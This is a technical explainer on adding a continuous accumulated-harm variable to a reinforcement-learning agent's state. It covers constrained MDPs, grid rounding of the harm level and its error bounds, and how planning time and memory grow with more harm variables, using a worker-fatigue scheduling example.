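# The cost of adding continuous harm levels to an agent's state

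## Why an agent may need to keep track of accumulated harm

State augmentation is a technique used in planning and in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. It adds a variable to the description of the agent's situation so that the agent can account for something the description left out. Accumulated harm is a natural candidate, because the damage from an action can depend on what happened before. A worker tires over a shift, a patient's body retains part of each dose of a drug, and a customer who has caught a company in several small lies stops believing it. One continuous number, the *harm level* h, can often represent the relevant part of that past. Adding it makes the agent's problem larger, by an amount that varies from slight to very large.

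### Markov decision processes

The standard model here is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). The Markov assumption is that P and r depend only on the current state and action, so earlier events matter only if the current state reflects them.

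A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state, while a randomised policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *value function* V^π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π. If a task never ends, this total may be infinite, so researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A task that stops after a fixed number of steps T, its *horizon*, needs no discounting.

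The highest value that any policy can reach from s, written V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The value of a state is thus the best available combination of immediate reward and expected value afterwards. A planner can solve the equation by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, with one number stored per state. With a finite horizon the planner works backwards from the last step instead.

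The equation does not refer to the past. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory of these models, describes it as an important property of MDPs that an agent can act optimally without using its history. This property holds only if the reward doesn't depend on history either, which may not be true when harm accumulates.

A *constrained* MDP adds a second signal, a cost c(s, a), and a *budget* B for the total cost. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car on a long route, where the cost is the fuel burnt on each road and the budget is the capacity of the tank. The agent may have to keep the *expected* total within B, averaged over many runs, or stay within B at every moment of every run. Whether it needs to remember past cost depends on which of these limits applies.

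### Harm that a per-step cost cannot express

An ordinary cost function assigns a number to the current state and action. This works for harm that simply adds up, such as soot from a vehicle that emits the same amount every kilometre, but not for a *threshold harm*, whose cost jumps when the accumulated harm passes a fixed value.

Suppose an agent assigns a worker either rest or intense work in each of three periods, and the worker gets hurt only if all three are intense. The injury can't be written as a sum of one penalty per period, even if the penalties differ between periods. One intense period and two rests cause no injury, whichever period is intense, so in every period the penalty for intense work must equal the penalty for rest. Three intense periods would then have the same total penalty as three rests, even though the worker gets hurt only in the first case.

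When people can recover from harm, the order of actions matters as well. Three intense periods in a row may injure a worker who could have managed the same three with rests in between. If the schedules differ in nothing else, any fixed cost c(s, a) gives both the same total, because they contain the same actions. A fixed cost per lie, by contrast, overstates harm that has saturated, because the tenth lie to a customer who already believes nothing does no further harm.

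Recovery alone does not require an agent to keep track of accumulated harm if the damage at every step is proportional to the harm level. Suppose that a share λ of the level, the *recovery factor*, survives each step. A dose d then adds d to the level now, λd at the next step, λ²d after that, and d/(1 − λ) in total over a long task. The designer can count this total, which is ten times the dose when λ = 0.9, at the moment of the dose, so an ordinary c(s, a) is enough. This no longer works if damage is not proportional to the level, the level has a ceiling, or the harm changes how the world responds.

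For those cases the model needs a *harm update*, a rule h′ = f(h, s, a) that gives the next harm level from the current level, the state and the action. In the table, d is the new harm from the current step, and D(h) is the damage at level h.

| Kind of harm | Harm update | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | h′ = h + d | D(h) = h |
| Saturating | h′ = min(1, h + d), or more gradually h′ = h + d(1 − h) | D(h) = h |
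| Recovering | h′ = λh + d, with λ below 1 | often steeper than h, for example h² |
| Threshold | any of the updates above | D(h) = 0 below the threshold, 1 from there on |
| Lost trust | after a breach h′ = h + k(1 − h); otherwise h′ = λh | depends on what the trust is for |

Trust has two rates in this table because people often lose trust faster than they regain it. With k = 0.5 and λ = 0.95, a single breach raises lost trust from 0 to 0.5, and halving that takes 14 steps of good conduct. These figures are illustrative. How quickly real customers forgive or real muscles recover has to be measured.

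### Adding the harm level to the state

The *base state* s is what the agent observed before a harm variable h was added. State augmentation replaces s with the pair (s, h), the *augmented state*. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives the transition rule for accumulated cost, which also applies to any harm update f. Under this rule, the probability of moving from (s, h) to (s′, h′) after action a is P(s′ | s, a) if h′ = f(h, s, a), and zero otherwise. The augmented state is Markov again, so the Bellman equation holds with (s, h) in place of s, and a cost may depend on h as it would on any other feature of the state.

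This is an instance of a more general construction. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) deals with objectives that depend on a whole sequence of rewards, such as the smallest reward along the way. It shows that any such problem becomes an ordinary MDP if the agent carries a memory variable with an update rule and receives the *change* in the objective as its reward at each step. The full list of past rewards always works as the memory, but it grows with every step, so the construction is useful when a few numbers can replace the list. The minimum or maximum requires one number, and the Sharpe ratio, a measure of investment return relative to its variability, requires three.

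Applied to harm, the recipe makes the cost of a step D(h′) − D(h), the damage after the step minus the damage before it. Over a horizon of T steps without discounting, these costs add up to

[D(h₁) − D(h₀)] + [D(h₂) − D(h₁)] + … + [D(h_T) − D(h_{T−1})] = D(h_T) − D(h₀).

The sum telescopes, because every intermediate level appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only final damage minus initial damage. This works for any D, including one with a jump. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same device for accumulated reward. The agent could also receive the total cost at the last step, but they prefer the differences because a learner then gets a signal about each action as it happens. They also note that the device is unnecessary if the function of the total is linear, because the difference then no longer depends on the total. For additive harm with D(h)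 = h, the per-step cost is just d, so the state doesn't need to include h.

The penalty D(h′) − D(h) is negative when the harm level h falls, so recovery offsets earlier penalties. This suits a designer who cares only about how tired the worker is at the end of the day, but it is wrong for an injury. If harm passes the threshold and later sinks back below it, the penalties add up to zero, as if nothing had happened. For the penalty to reflect lasting damage, the agent has to remember the highest harm level so far, m, and update it by m′ = max(m, h′). The penalty is then D(m′) − D(m), which is never negative if D does not decrease. This requires a second variable, though a yes-or-no flag is enough when there is a single threshold.

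Keeping track of a peak can improve an agent's results. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its top speed low. Some agents carried the running maximum speed in their state and were penalized when it increased, while others received a conventional penalty on the squared speed at every step. Across a range of penalty weights, with five training runs at each, the first group found a better trade-off between landing reward and top speed. The comparison covers one small simulation and one additive substitute for the peak penalty, so it is weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere.

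With a discount factor γ below 1, the intermediate terms no longer cancel completely. The total becomes γ^(T−1)·D(h_T) − D(h₀), plus a penalty of (1 − γ)·γ^(t−1)·D(h_t) for every intermediate step t. This total also penalizes the time the agent spends at each harm level, and it penalizes early damage more than late damage. A designer may want that, but it is a different objective from minimizing final damage.

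### When the agent needs the memory and when it does not

If harm is additive and the limit applies to its expected total, the agent doesn't need h. McMahan and Zhu cite as well known that some randomised policy based only on the present state is optimal under such a limit. For discounted problems, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the stronger result that, with M limits, some optimal policy is the same at every step and uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. With one limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. The agent can ignore past harm because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the expected total depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, not on how those visits are grouped within a single run.

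Designers sometimes track accumulated harm even when an agent could act optimally without it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) assumes that a policy without memory is optimal, but still adds the accumulated violation of a limit on long-run average cost to the state. The purpose is to make the penalty a fixed function of the state during learning. The usual method keeps adjusting a penalty weight, which changes the reward while the agent is still learning about it.

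An agent may need to keep track of accumulated harm when the limit has to hold in every run. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023), a paper on an algorithm called Safety Critic Policy Optimization, illustrates this with an example that has two states and two actions. An episode lasts 10 steps, time in one of the states adds to the cost, and the total cost may not exceed 5. The agent does best to stay in the costly state for five steps and then leave. A policy based only on the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same at the fifth step as at the first. Adding the cumulative cost to the state solves the problem but raises the number of states from 2 to 20.

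Because the harm in this example is predictable, an agent with a clock could count to five and leave on time without keeping any record of harm. The harm would have to be uncertain for the example to show that the agent needs to remember it.

McMahan and Zhu give that case in the proof of their Proposition 1. Their example has one state, two actions and two steps. At the first step, the agent incurs a cost of either B or 0, each with probability 1/2, whichever action it takes. At the second step, one action earns a reward of x and costs B, while the other earns and costs nothing. The agent's total cost must never exceed its budget of B.

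An agent that remembers the first cost takes the rewarding action exactly when that cost was 0, and earns x/2 on average. An agent that does not remember takes the rewarding action with some probability p, which cannot depend on the first cost. It breaks the limit with probability p/2, so to be safe it must set p = 0 and earn nothing. Since x can be arbitrarily large, the loss from forgetting is unbounded. A clock does not help, because the agent already knows it is at the second step.

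The same two steps show how much the kind of limit matters. If the *expected* total may not exceed B, the forgetful agent can set p = 1/2. Its expected total is then B/2 + B/2 = B, and it earns x/2, as much as the agent with the memory. In a quarter of all runs, however, it accumulates 2B, which in the fuel example means that the car runs out of fuel on the road. Lowering the expected limit does not help, because ruling out these runs requires a limit of B/2, under which the agent again earns nothing.

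This is a worst case, built to make the loss as large as possible. A forgetful agent would lose much less if the harm were nearly predictable. The same paper also shows that the agent does not have to remember the separate costs, since their running total is enough for an optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for damage that comes in single units, with the remaining budget as the added variable. Both results concern harm that never fades. If harm does fade, an old dose counts for less than a fresh one, so the harm level h replaces the running total.

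### A worked example: rest, moderate and intense work

A small scheduling problem is enough to put figures on most of this. An agent assigns work to one person. There are 20 base states, which may stand for twenty situations at the workplace, some of which make hard work more valuable than others. In each the agent chooses among rest, moderate work and intense work, with doses of fatigue of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The harm update is

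h′ = min(1, 0.9h + dose),

so the recovery factor is 0.9 and the harm level stays between 0 and 1. Damage occurs when h reaches 0.8. The designer may treat this as a cost or as a limit that the agent must never reach. Unless stated otherwise, fatigue has no effect on how the base state changes.

Under constant moderate work from h = 0, the level after t steps is h = 1 − 0.9^t. It is 0.794 after 15 steps and crosses the threshold at step 16, when it reaches 0.815. Under intense work, the level crosses the threshold at step 3, rising from 0.3 to 0.57 to 0.813. Recovery is slow in both cases, as halving the level takes seven steps of rest.

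The update also shows which actions are safe at the next step. Intense work keeps the level below 0.8 only if h is now below about 0.556, and moderate work only if h is below about 0.778. Above about 0.778, the agent has to choose rest. These boundaries are the same in all 20 base states, and an agent that observes only s cannot tell which side of them it is on.

Such an agent could still follow a fixed schedule. Repeating three moderate steps and one rest forever from h = 0 produces peaks in h that approach 0.788 and never reach the threshold. But a fixed schedule does not depend on the base state. The agent needs h to save intense work for the situations where it is worth most, and to know whether the worker can tolerate it when one arises.

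The harm level h is hard to handle because it is continuous. After just two steps from a fresh start, the nine possible action sequences lead to nine different harm levels. A planner therefore has to round or approximate h, which introduces errors, and it uses time and memory for every level it keeps. A learner needs data at many harm levels, and a neural network may have to act at levels it never encountered in training. Where nobody can measure h, the agent has to act on an estimate.

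## Rounding a continuous harm level to a grid

A planner that stores one value for every augmented state (s, h) needs a finite list of harm levels. Some problems have a finite list without any rounding. If the worker in the scheduling example never recovered, doses of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 would always give one of the 11 multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1. The planner could then count harm in whole tenths with no loss of accuracy. Storing the levels as decimals is riskier, because binary floating-point numbers cannot represent 0.1 exactly, and the planner may treat 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.3 as different levels.

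With a recovery factor of 0.9, each step adds a decimal place to the harm level. Constant moderate work from h = 0 leads to 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.3439 and so on. With three actions, the worker can reach up to 3^t different levels after t steps, or 59,049 after ten. The ceiling at 1 merges some of these, but below it no two action sequences of the same length lead to the same level.

### Level count and numerical precision

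McMahan and Zhu build the list of levels forwards from the start of the task. At each step, they take every total the agent may have reached so far and add every possible cost of every action that cannot break the budget. This keeps the list short because it leaves out totals that no safe sequence of actions produces. They call the largest number of different totals at any one step the *cost diversity*, which corresponds to the level count D (a plain number, unlike the damage function D(h)).

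Their bound on D depends on how precisely the costs are specified. If every cost fits into b binary digits and the task lasts T steps, then for a single budget

D ≤ T · 2^(b+1).

The doses, counted in tenths, are 0, 1 and 3. These fit into two binary digits, so the bound for 50 steps without recovery is 400, though the ceiling keeps the actual number of harm levels at 11. Each further digit doubles the bound, which exceeds 400 billion at 32 digits. McMahan and Zhu note that every real computer works with a fixed number of digits, so D is always finite in practice, but they concede that the exact method can require too much computation to be practical when the precision is high.

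The bound relies on the fact that adding two numbers with b digits after the decimal point never produces a longer fraction. Multiplying by 0.9 does, so when harm recovers in proportion to its level, limiting doses to b digits doesn't keep the list short, and the planner has to round the level itself. A fixed amount of recovery per rest would be easier to handle because it is a negative cost, which the model already allows for refuelling stations.

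### Which way to round

Suppose the planner uses a grid with spacing Δ = 0.1 and rounds the harm level after every step. Under constant moderate work, the true level reaches 0.8 at step 16.

If the planner rounds down, the level goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, which becomes 0.1 again, and it stays there. If the planner rounds to the nearest 0.1, the level rises to 0.5, and the next value is 0.55, exactly halfway between 0.5 and 0.6. If ties round down, the level stays at 0.5. If they round up, the level moves to 0.6, the next value is 0.64, and the level stays at 0.6. The level never reaches 0.8 in either case, so a plan that injures the worker at step 16 appears safe however long it runs. If the planner always rounds up, the level rises by 0.1 at every step and reaches 0.8 at step 8 instead of step 16.

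These failures occur because rounding distorts recovery. True recovery removes a tenth of the level per step, which is less than 0.1 at any level below 1. Rounding down turns this into a fixed recovery of 0.1 per step, which exactly cancels a moderate dose. Rounding up removes recovery altogether, since a worker at 0.5 who rests drops to 0.45, which rounds back up to 0.5. Below the ceiling, the planner then solves the problem without recovery, so it allows only seven moderate steps in the whole task, however many rests lie between them. The worker could safely repeat three moderate steps and a rest forever.

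A finer grid reduces both errors. The table shows the step at which the rounded level first reaches 0.8 under constant moderate work. The correct step is 16.

| Grid spacing Δ | Levels from 0 to 1 | Rounding down | Rounding to nearest | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | never | never | 8 |
| 0.02 | 51 | 19 | 15 or 16, depending on ties | 13 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 17 | 15 or 16, depending on ties | 14 |

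Rounding to the nearest level gives the smallest error here once the grid is fine enough, but it can overestimate or underestimate the level. A designer who must never let the level reach 0.8 may prefer to round up, despite the larger error, because rounding up never underestimates the level as long as the harm update never turns a higher level now into a lower level later.

### Interpolating between levels

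The planner can use both neighbouring grid points instead of choosing one. The harm level 0.19 lies nine tenths of the way from 0.1 to 0.2, so the planner treats it as a 90% chance of being at 0.2 and a 10% chance of being at 0.1. The mean is still 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.19. In the Bellman equation, the planner estimates the value at 0.19 as the average of the stored values at 0.1 and 0.2, weighted by these probabilities.

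Because the update 0.9h + dose is linear below the ceiling, the mean also stays correct over many steps. Under constant moderate work, it equals the true level, 1 − 0.9^t, even with Δ = 0.1. The level no longer gets stuck, because there is always some chance of moving up.

The true harm level is certain, but interpolation gives the planner's model a distribution over levels. Each step adds at most Δ²/4 to the variance, the largest value for a split between two points Δ apart. Recovery multiplies the existing variance by λ², so the standard deviation never exceeds Δ/(2√(1 − λ²)), which is about 1.15Δ for λ = 0.9. Without recovery, the limit is Δ√T/2 after T steps, or about 3.5Δ after 50.

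How much the spread matters depends on the damage function. If damage is h², the model overstates mean damage by exactly the variance of the level, which is at most 0.013 on the coarse grid. The distortion is greater if damage depends on whether the level has reached a threshold, such as 0.8. For Δ = 0.1 and constant moderate work, the model gives a 15% chance that the level has reached 0.8 by step 10 and a 68% chance by step 15, when the true level is 0.794. At step 16 the true level has passed 0.8, but the model gives a 24% chance that it has not.

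Interpolation does not help when the limit must hold in every run. There is a positive probability that the level moves to the upper neighbour at every step, about 1.8% for the first eight steps. A planner that must exclude every possible violation has to plan for this path too, so it is as cautious as if it had rounded up.

### How rounding errors add up

The size of the error follows from comparing the true level h with the rounded level ĥ under the same actions. If the planner rounds down, each rounding removes less than Δ. The error e = h − ĥ then satisfies

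e_{t+1} = λ·e_t + (something between 0 and Δ),

because recovery shrinks the old error along with the level itself. The ceiling cannot increase the gap between two levels. Starting from e₀ = 0, the error after T steps is at most

Δ · (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1)).

Without recovery, λ is 1 and every term in the bracket is 1, so the bound is TΔ. With recovery, λ is below 1 and the sum stays below 1/(1 − λ) however long the task lasts, so the error never exceeds Δ/(1 − λ). Rounding up overstates the harm level by at most the same amounts, and rounding to the nearest level halves the bounds.

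Recovery makes an exact list of harm levels impossible, but it reduces the number of levels needed for a rounded list. Suppose the designer tolerates an error of 0.05 over 50 steps and rounds down. Without recovery, the spacing must be 0.05/50 = 0.001, which takes 1,001 levels between 0 and 1. With recovery at λ = 0.9, the spacing can be 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.005, which takes 201 levels. A 500-step task needs 10,001 levels without recovery and still only 201 with it.

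The benefit shrinks as recovery slows. With λ = 0.99 the error can reach 100Δ, so over 50 steps the ordinary bound TΔ is tighter. These bounds describe the worst case, but constant moderate work comes close to it. On the grid with Δ = 0.1, the rounded level stays at 0.1 while the true level approaches 1, so the error approaches 0.9, against a bound of 1.

For other harm updates, the error bound replaces λ with the factor by which a small difference in h grows or shrinks in one step. In the lost-trust update of the previous section, this factor is 1 − k after a breach and λ otherwise, so rounding errors fade in both cases. Rounding errors grow when existing harm causes more harm, as with an untreated injury that gets worse. If the level grows by 10% per step on its own, the error bound after 50 steps is about 1,164Δ, so the grid must be extremely fine.

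An agent that can compute h exactly can keep it at full precision while acting and round only to look up an action. Its record of the harm then contains no accumulated error, but the policy it looks up still comes from the planner's distorted model. The sequence of rounded states is also no longer an MDP, as Kara and Yüksel (2023) stress in *Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs under Average Cost Criteria*. On a grid with Δ = 0.1, for example, the levels 0.10 and 0.19 both round down to 0.1, but after a moderate step they become 0.19 and 0.271, which round down to 0.1 and 0.2. The rounded level alone does not determine what happens next, so earlier observations become informative again, even though h was added to the state to make them unnecessary.

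### When costs and transitions vary smoothly

An error of 0.05 in the harm level matters little if the cost barely changes over that distance. General theorems make this precise for *Lipschitz* functions, whose values at any two points differ by at most a constant K times the distance between the points.

*On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2015) divides a continuous state space into n cells around grid points. It averages the costs and transition probabilities within each cell using a chosen weighting, such as a uniform one. In the scheduling example, a uniform weighting over the levels from 0.1 to 0.2 would give moderate work an 11% chance of staying in that cell and an 89% chance of moving to the next, much as interpolation does. The planner solves the resulting finite MDP and applies its policy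 to the original problem, with one action per cell in each base state.

Their theorem bounds the loss of this policy, compared with the best possible one, by a constant times

n^(−1/d),

where d now stands for the number of continuous dimensions. With one harm variable, doubling the number of grid points halves the bound. With two, halving it takes four times as many points. The assumptions are as follows:

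- The states and actions lie in closed and bounded sets, and the cost is bounded and continuous.
- For each action, the cost changes by at most K₁ times the distance between two states.
- For each action, the distributions of the next state from two starting points differ by at most K₂ times the distance between those points. The measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
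- The product γK₂ is below 1, where γ is the discount factor.

A harm level with proportional recovery meets the conditions on transitions. If the base state moves independently of the harm, two levels that differ by x differ by at most λx after the same action, so K₂ = λ. Even without recovery, when λ = 1, γK₂ is below 1. Harm that grows by 10% per step violates the condition γK₂ < 1 at γ = 0.99, because 0.99 · 1.1 = 1.089.

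Recovery also makes the value function flatter. Saldi and colleagues show that the optimal value changes by at most K₁/(1 − γK₂) per unit of distance. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100·K₁ without recovery and about 9.2·K₁ with λ = 0.9. A given error in h can therefore change the optimal value much less if the harm soon fades.

The rate n^(−1/d) is more useful than the constant in front of it. For γ = 0.99, λ = 0.9 and harm levels between 0 and 1, the bound is about 64 million · K₁/n. If per-step costs lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, so with K₁ = 1 the bound is informative only above about 640,000 grid points. The table above suggests that far fewer levels may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

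However, no general proof can improve the rate. Saldi and colleagues construct a problem in which the penalty is the distance between the state and the action, so the best action copies the state exactly. Noise keeps the state spread out, and a policy with n cells can choose only n different actions, so its average error is proportional to n^(−1/d). The argument requires a continuous range of actions, so it does not rule out a faster rate for an agent with only three actions.

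Kara and Yüksel prove a similar bound for a task that never ends and has no discounting. If transitions bring any two states closer together by a factor K₂ below 1, the best long-run average cost in the rounded model differs from the true one by at most K₁/(1 − K₂) times the rounding distance, where K₁ is the slope of the cost. With K₂ = λ, this is the harm level's error bound, Δ/(1 − λ), multiplied by that slope. This result covers only the estimate of the best achievable cost. For a bound on the policy itself, they also require that all states and actions share some minimum probability of leading to the same next states, and a harm level that follows a fixed formula does not meet this requirement.

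Some other results exclude such a harm level for a similar reason. Saldi and colleagues offer a version of their theorem without the condition γK₂ < 1, but it measures the difference between distributions by total variation, which depends on how much they overlap and ignores distance. If two harm levels differ by a millionth, each leads with certainty to a different next level, so the two distributions don't overlap and their total variation distance is at its maximum. *Reinforcement Learning for Discounted and Ergodic Control of Diffusion Processes* (Bayraktar, Kara and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learning method with rounded states comes close to optimal for processes in continuous time. But it assumes bounded Lipschitz costs and random noise in every direction of the state space, and a computed harm level has no noise of its own. The Wasserstein version of Saldi and colleagues' theorem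 is therefore the one that fits.

### Why a threshold breaks the guarantee

Threshold harm violates the condition on costs. In the scheduling example, the damage is 0 at a level of 0.7999 and 1 at 0.8. The difference in cost remains 1 however close the lower level gets to 0.8, so no finite K₁ exists.

Rounding errors now matter only near the threshold, but they can have a large effect there. With Δ = 0.005 and rounding down, the error never exceeds 0.05, so the planner can misjudge only true levels between 0.8 and 0.85. Constant moderate work brings the harm level into this range. At step 16, the true level is 0.815 and the rounded level is 0.795. The error is only 0.02, well within the tolerance, but the planner records no injury at the step when it occurs. Good policies also tend to operate near the threshold, because leaving capacity unused loses reward.

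If the threshold is a simplification, the designer can replace the jump with a gradual rise. If the probability of injury rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the level goes from 0.75 to 0.85, K₁ is 10 and the theorem applies again. A narrower transition makes K₁ larger and requires a proportionally finer grid, at least near the threshold. An uneven grid can put its extra levels there.

When the harm limit must hold in every run, the best achievable value can jump as well. McMahan and Zhu prove that this value is then a continuous function of the rewards but a discontinuous function of the harm each action causes and of the limit. For example, an agent may have two jobs available, each of which earns 1 and causes harm of 0.4. If there is no recovery and total harm may not exceed 0.8, the agent does both and earns 2. If each job causes harm of 0.401 instead, the agent can do only one and earns 1.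 An arbitrarily small error in the harm values can therefore halve the best achievable value, and in general no grid is fine enough to rule this out.

### Rounding down with a guarantee

McMahan and Zhu respond by relaxing the limit instead of the value. (Insisting on the exact limits while approximating the value is NP-hard in general.) Their method is for additive costs and works on a grid of multiples of Δ. After each step, the agent rounds the new cost down to a multiple of Δ and adds it to its running total:

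new rounded total = old rounded total + Δ · ⌊cost/Δ⌋,

where ⌊x⌋ is the largest whole number not above x. The planner solves the problem with these rounded totals, and the agent carries the same rounded total while acting. Plan and execution therefore follow the same rule, and the pair of base state and rounded total is again Markov.

The grid needs to cover only a limited range, since the total may not exceed B. If c_max is the largest cost of a single step, an agent whose total has fallen to B − T·c_max can no longer exceed B in the remaining steps, so lower totals don't need separate levels. The grid therefore needs at most T·c_max/Δ + 2 levels. The method also works when costs come from a continuous distribution and an exact list of totals would be infinite, as long as the costs are bounded above.

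Since each step loses less than Δ, the true total exceeds the rounded one by at most TΔ at the end. Two guarantees follow:

- The agent's true total never exceeds B + TΔ.
- Its expected reward is at least as high as that of the best policy that obeys the true limit B.

The second holds because rounding down never overstates an action's harm. Every policy that stays within the true limit also stays within the limit in the rounded problem, so the planner chooses from all of these policies and possibly some that exceed the true limit.

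To keep the overshoot within ε, the designer sets Δ = ε/T. The spacing has to shrink as the horizon grows because a cost just below Δ is rounded down to zero, and the agent may incur such a cost at every step. For ε = 0.05 and T = 50, the spacing is again 0.001. If a single cost can be as large as 0.3, the formula allows for about 15,000 levels, but most of these are for negative totals. If no cost is negative and B = 0.8, the totals run from 0 to 0.8, so 801 levels are enough.

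The same reasoning extends to recovering harm if the agent rounds the whole of λh + dose down and harm does not affect the rewards or the base state. The rounded level still never exceeds the true one, so the value guarantee still holds, and the overshoot is at most Δ/(1 − λ). A spacing of ε(1 − λ), or 0.005 in the example, therefore keeps the overshoot within ε for any horizon. The value guarantee also holds on a grid that is far too coarse, so it is not enough by itself. With Δ = 0.1, the bound allows an overshoot of 1, and the agent wrongly treats constant moderate work as safe.

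### Planning with a smaller budget

If the limit must hold exactly, McMahan and Zhu run the same method with a budget of B − ε, so any overshoot stays within the true budget B. This weakens the guarantee on reward, because the resulting policy is only guaranteed to do as well as the best policy for the smaller budget.

In the case with two jobs, each with harm of 0.4, a margin of 0.05 reduces the budget from 0.8 to 0.75. Only one job fits, so the agent earns 1 instead of 2, although doing both would have been safe. If unavoidable harm uses up nearly the whole budget, the planner may find no permitted policy. A smaller ε makes the margin smaller and the grid finer, but in the two-job case any margin above zero rules out the second job.

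McMahan and Zhu found much smaller losses in simulation. They generated problems with one state and two actions, in which the agent could skip each step or accept a reward and a cost, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. They ran ten trials per horizon, with horizons from 10 to 50 steps, budgets of 0.1 and 10, and a permitted overshoot of 10% of the budget. The optimal value lies between the value of the method that may overshoot and that of the safe method, which uses a reduced budget. These two values were close even in the trial with the largest gap at each horizon, so the safe method lost little.

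They also conclude from the similar rewards that the first method barely exceeded its budget. This does not follow, because a policy can exceed its budget and gain almost no reward from doing so. Random costs are also a favourable test, because an agent with many small, varied options can usually fill most of a slightly smaller budget. An agent with a few large options may have to give up one of them entirely.

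The loss is easier to control when the limit applies to expected harm. The agent needs h for such a limit only when damage is not proportional to h. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, 2018) assumes that some policy stays strictly below every limit. Reducing the limits by a small ε then worsens the optimal value by at most Kε for a fixed K. For long-run averages, K is twice the largest per-step cost in the objective divided by the slack of that policy, so tightening a limit that the agent can only just meet can worsen the value considerably. Under Lipschitz conditions, the optimal discounted value also converges at the rate n^(−1/d), as it does without limits.

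The difference arises because randomising lets the agent use up the reduced budget exactly, as the two jobs show. Under an *expected* limit of 0.75, the agent always does the first job and does the second with probability 0.875. Its expected harm is 0.4 + 0.875 · 0.4 = 0.75, and it earns 1.875 on average, which is a loss of 0.125, compared with a loss of 1 under the strict limit. Saldi also uses this margin to turn the solution of the rounded problem into a policy that obeys the original limits, but in proving that step he measures transitions by total variation, so the proof does not cover a harm level that the agent computes exactly.

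## How planning time and memory grow with the number of harm variables

An agent often needs more than one harm variable. One that assigns work to three people needs a fatigue level for each of them, and computing a penalty for lasting damage requires the highest level so far as well as the current one. Each new variable multiplies the number of augmented states by its number of levels. With 100 levels per variable, the 20 base states of the scheduling example become 2,000 augmented states with one harm variable, 200,000 with two and 20 million with three.

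### The work in one sweep

*Value iteration* is the standard name for solving the Bellman equation by repeated updates from an initial guess, such as zero everywhere. One pass through all the augmented states is a *sweep*. For each pair (s, h) and each action a, the planner computes

r(s, h, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, h′), with h′ = f(h, s, a),

where r(s, h, a) is the reward minus the cost of harm, and keeps the largest result. The next harm level h′ is the same for every next base state, so the sum has only 20 terms. With one harm variable, a sweep takes 2,000 · 3 · 20 = 120,000 multiplications.

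A general-purpose planner that isn't given the harm update uses a full transition table, which lists a probability for every next augmented state. Each sum therefore has 2,000 terms, and a sweep takes 12 million multiplications. At least 99% of these are by zero, because at most 20 of the 2,000 next states are possible. Each further harm variable multiplies the work by 100 if the planner uses the harm update and by 10,000 if it uses the full table.

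The number of sweeps does not depend on the number of harm variables. If per-step costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the initial guess of zero is wrong by at most 100. Each sweep reduces the largest possible error by 1%, so 917 sweeps bring it down to 0.01. The table shows the total time at a billion multiplications per second, excluding time spent reading memory.

| Harm variables | Augmented states | Multiplications per sweep, harm update | Time for 917 sweeps | Multiplications per sweep, full table | Time for 917 sweeps |
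|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 120,000 | 0.1 seconds | 12 million | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 200,000 | 12 million | 11 seconds | 120 billion | 31 hours |
| 3 | 20 million | 1.2 billion | 18 minutes | 1.2 quadrillion | 35 years |

Making the values more accurate takes little computation by comparison, about 229 sweeps for each further decimal place. The planner may need some of this extra accuracy, because small errors in the values can add up to a larger loss once the agent acts on them. A value error of 0.01 only guarantees that the policy loses no more than about 2 in total, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 takes 1,443 sweeps. A long fixed horizon need not add much computation either. *Solving H-horizon, stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log(H)*, a paper from the late 1980s, gives a method for approximately solving discounted tasks in time that grows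 only with the logarithm of the horizon.

Memory grows the same way. At 8 bytes per number, the values take up 16 kilobytes with one harm variable, 160 megabytes with three, 16 gigabytes with four, and 1.6 terabytes with five. The full transition table needs 960 gigabytes with just two variables, but a planner that computes h′ from the harm update needs only the 1,200 probabilities P(s′ | s, a). If the task has a fixed horizon, the best action also depends on the step, so the agent has to store a separate policy for each step.

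As long as harm does not affect the base state, the planner can reduce the work of interpolating between grid levels by first averaging over the next base states at every grid level and then interpolating between the averages. For one variable, interpolation then adds 12,000 multiplications to the original 120,000. With k variables, a harm level has 2^k neighbouring grid points, so for three variables interpolation adds 480 million multiplications to the original 1.2 billion.

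Recovery reduces the number of augmented states by a larger factor when there are several harm variables. In the earlier 50-step example, the planner needed 1,001 levels per variable without recovery and 201 with it. Without recovery, there are therefore about 5 times as many augmented states with one harm variable and about 124 times as many with three.

### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the growth

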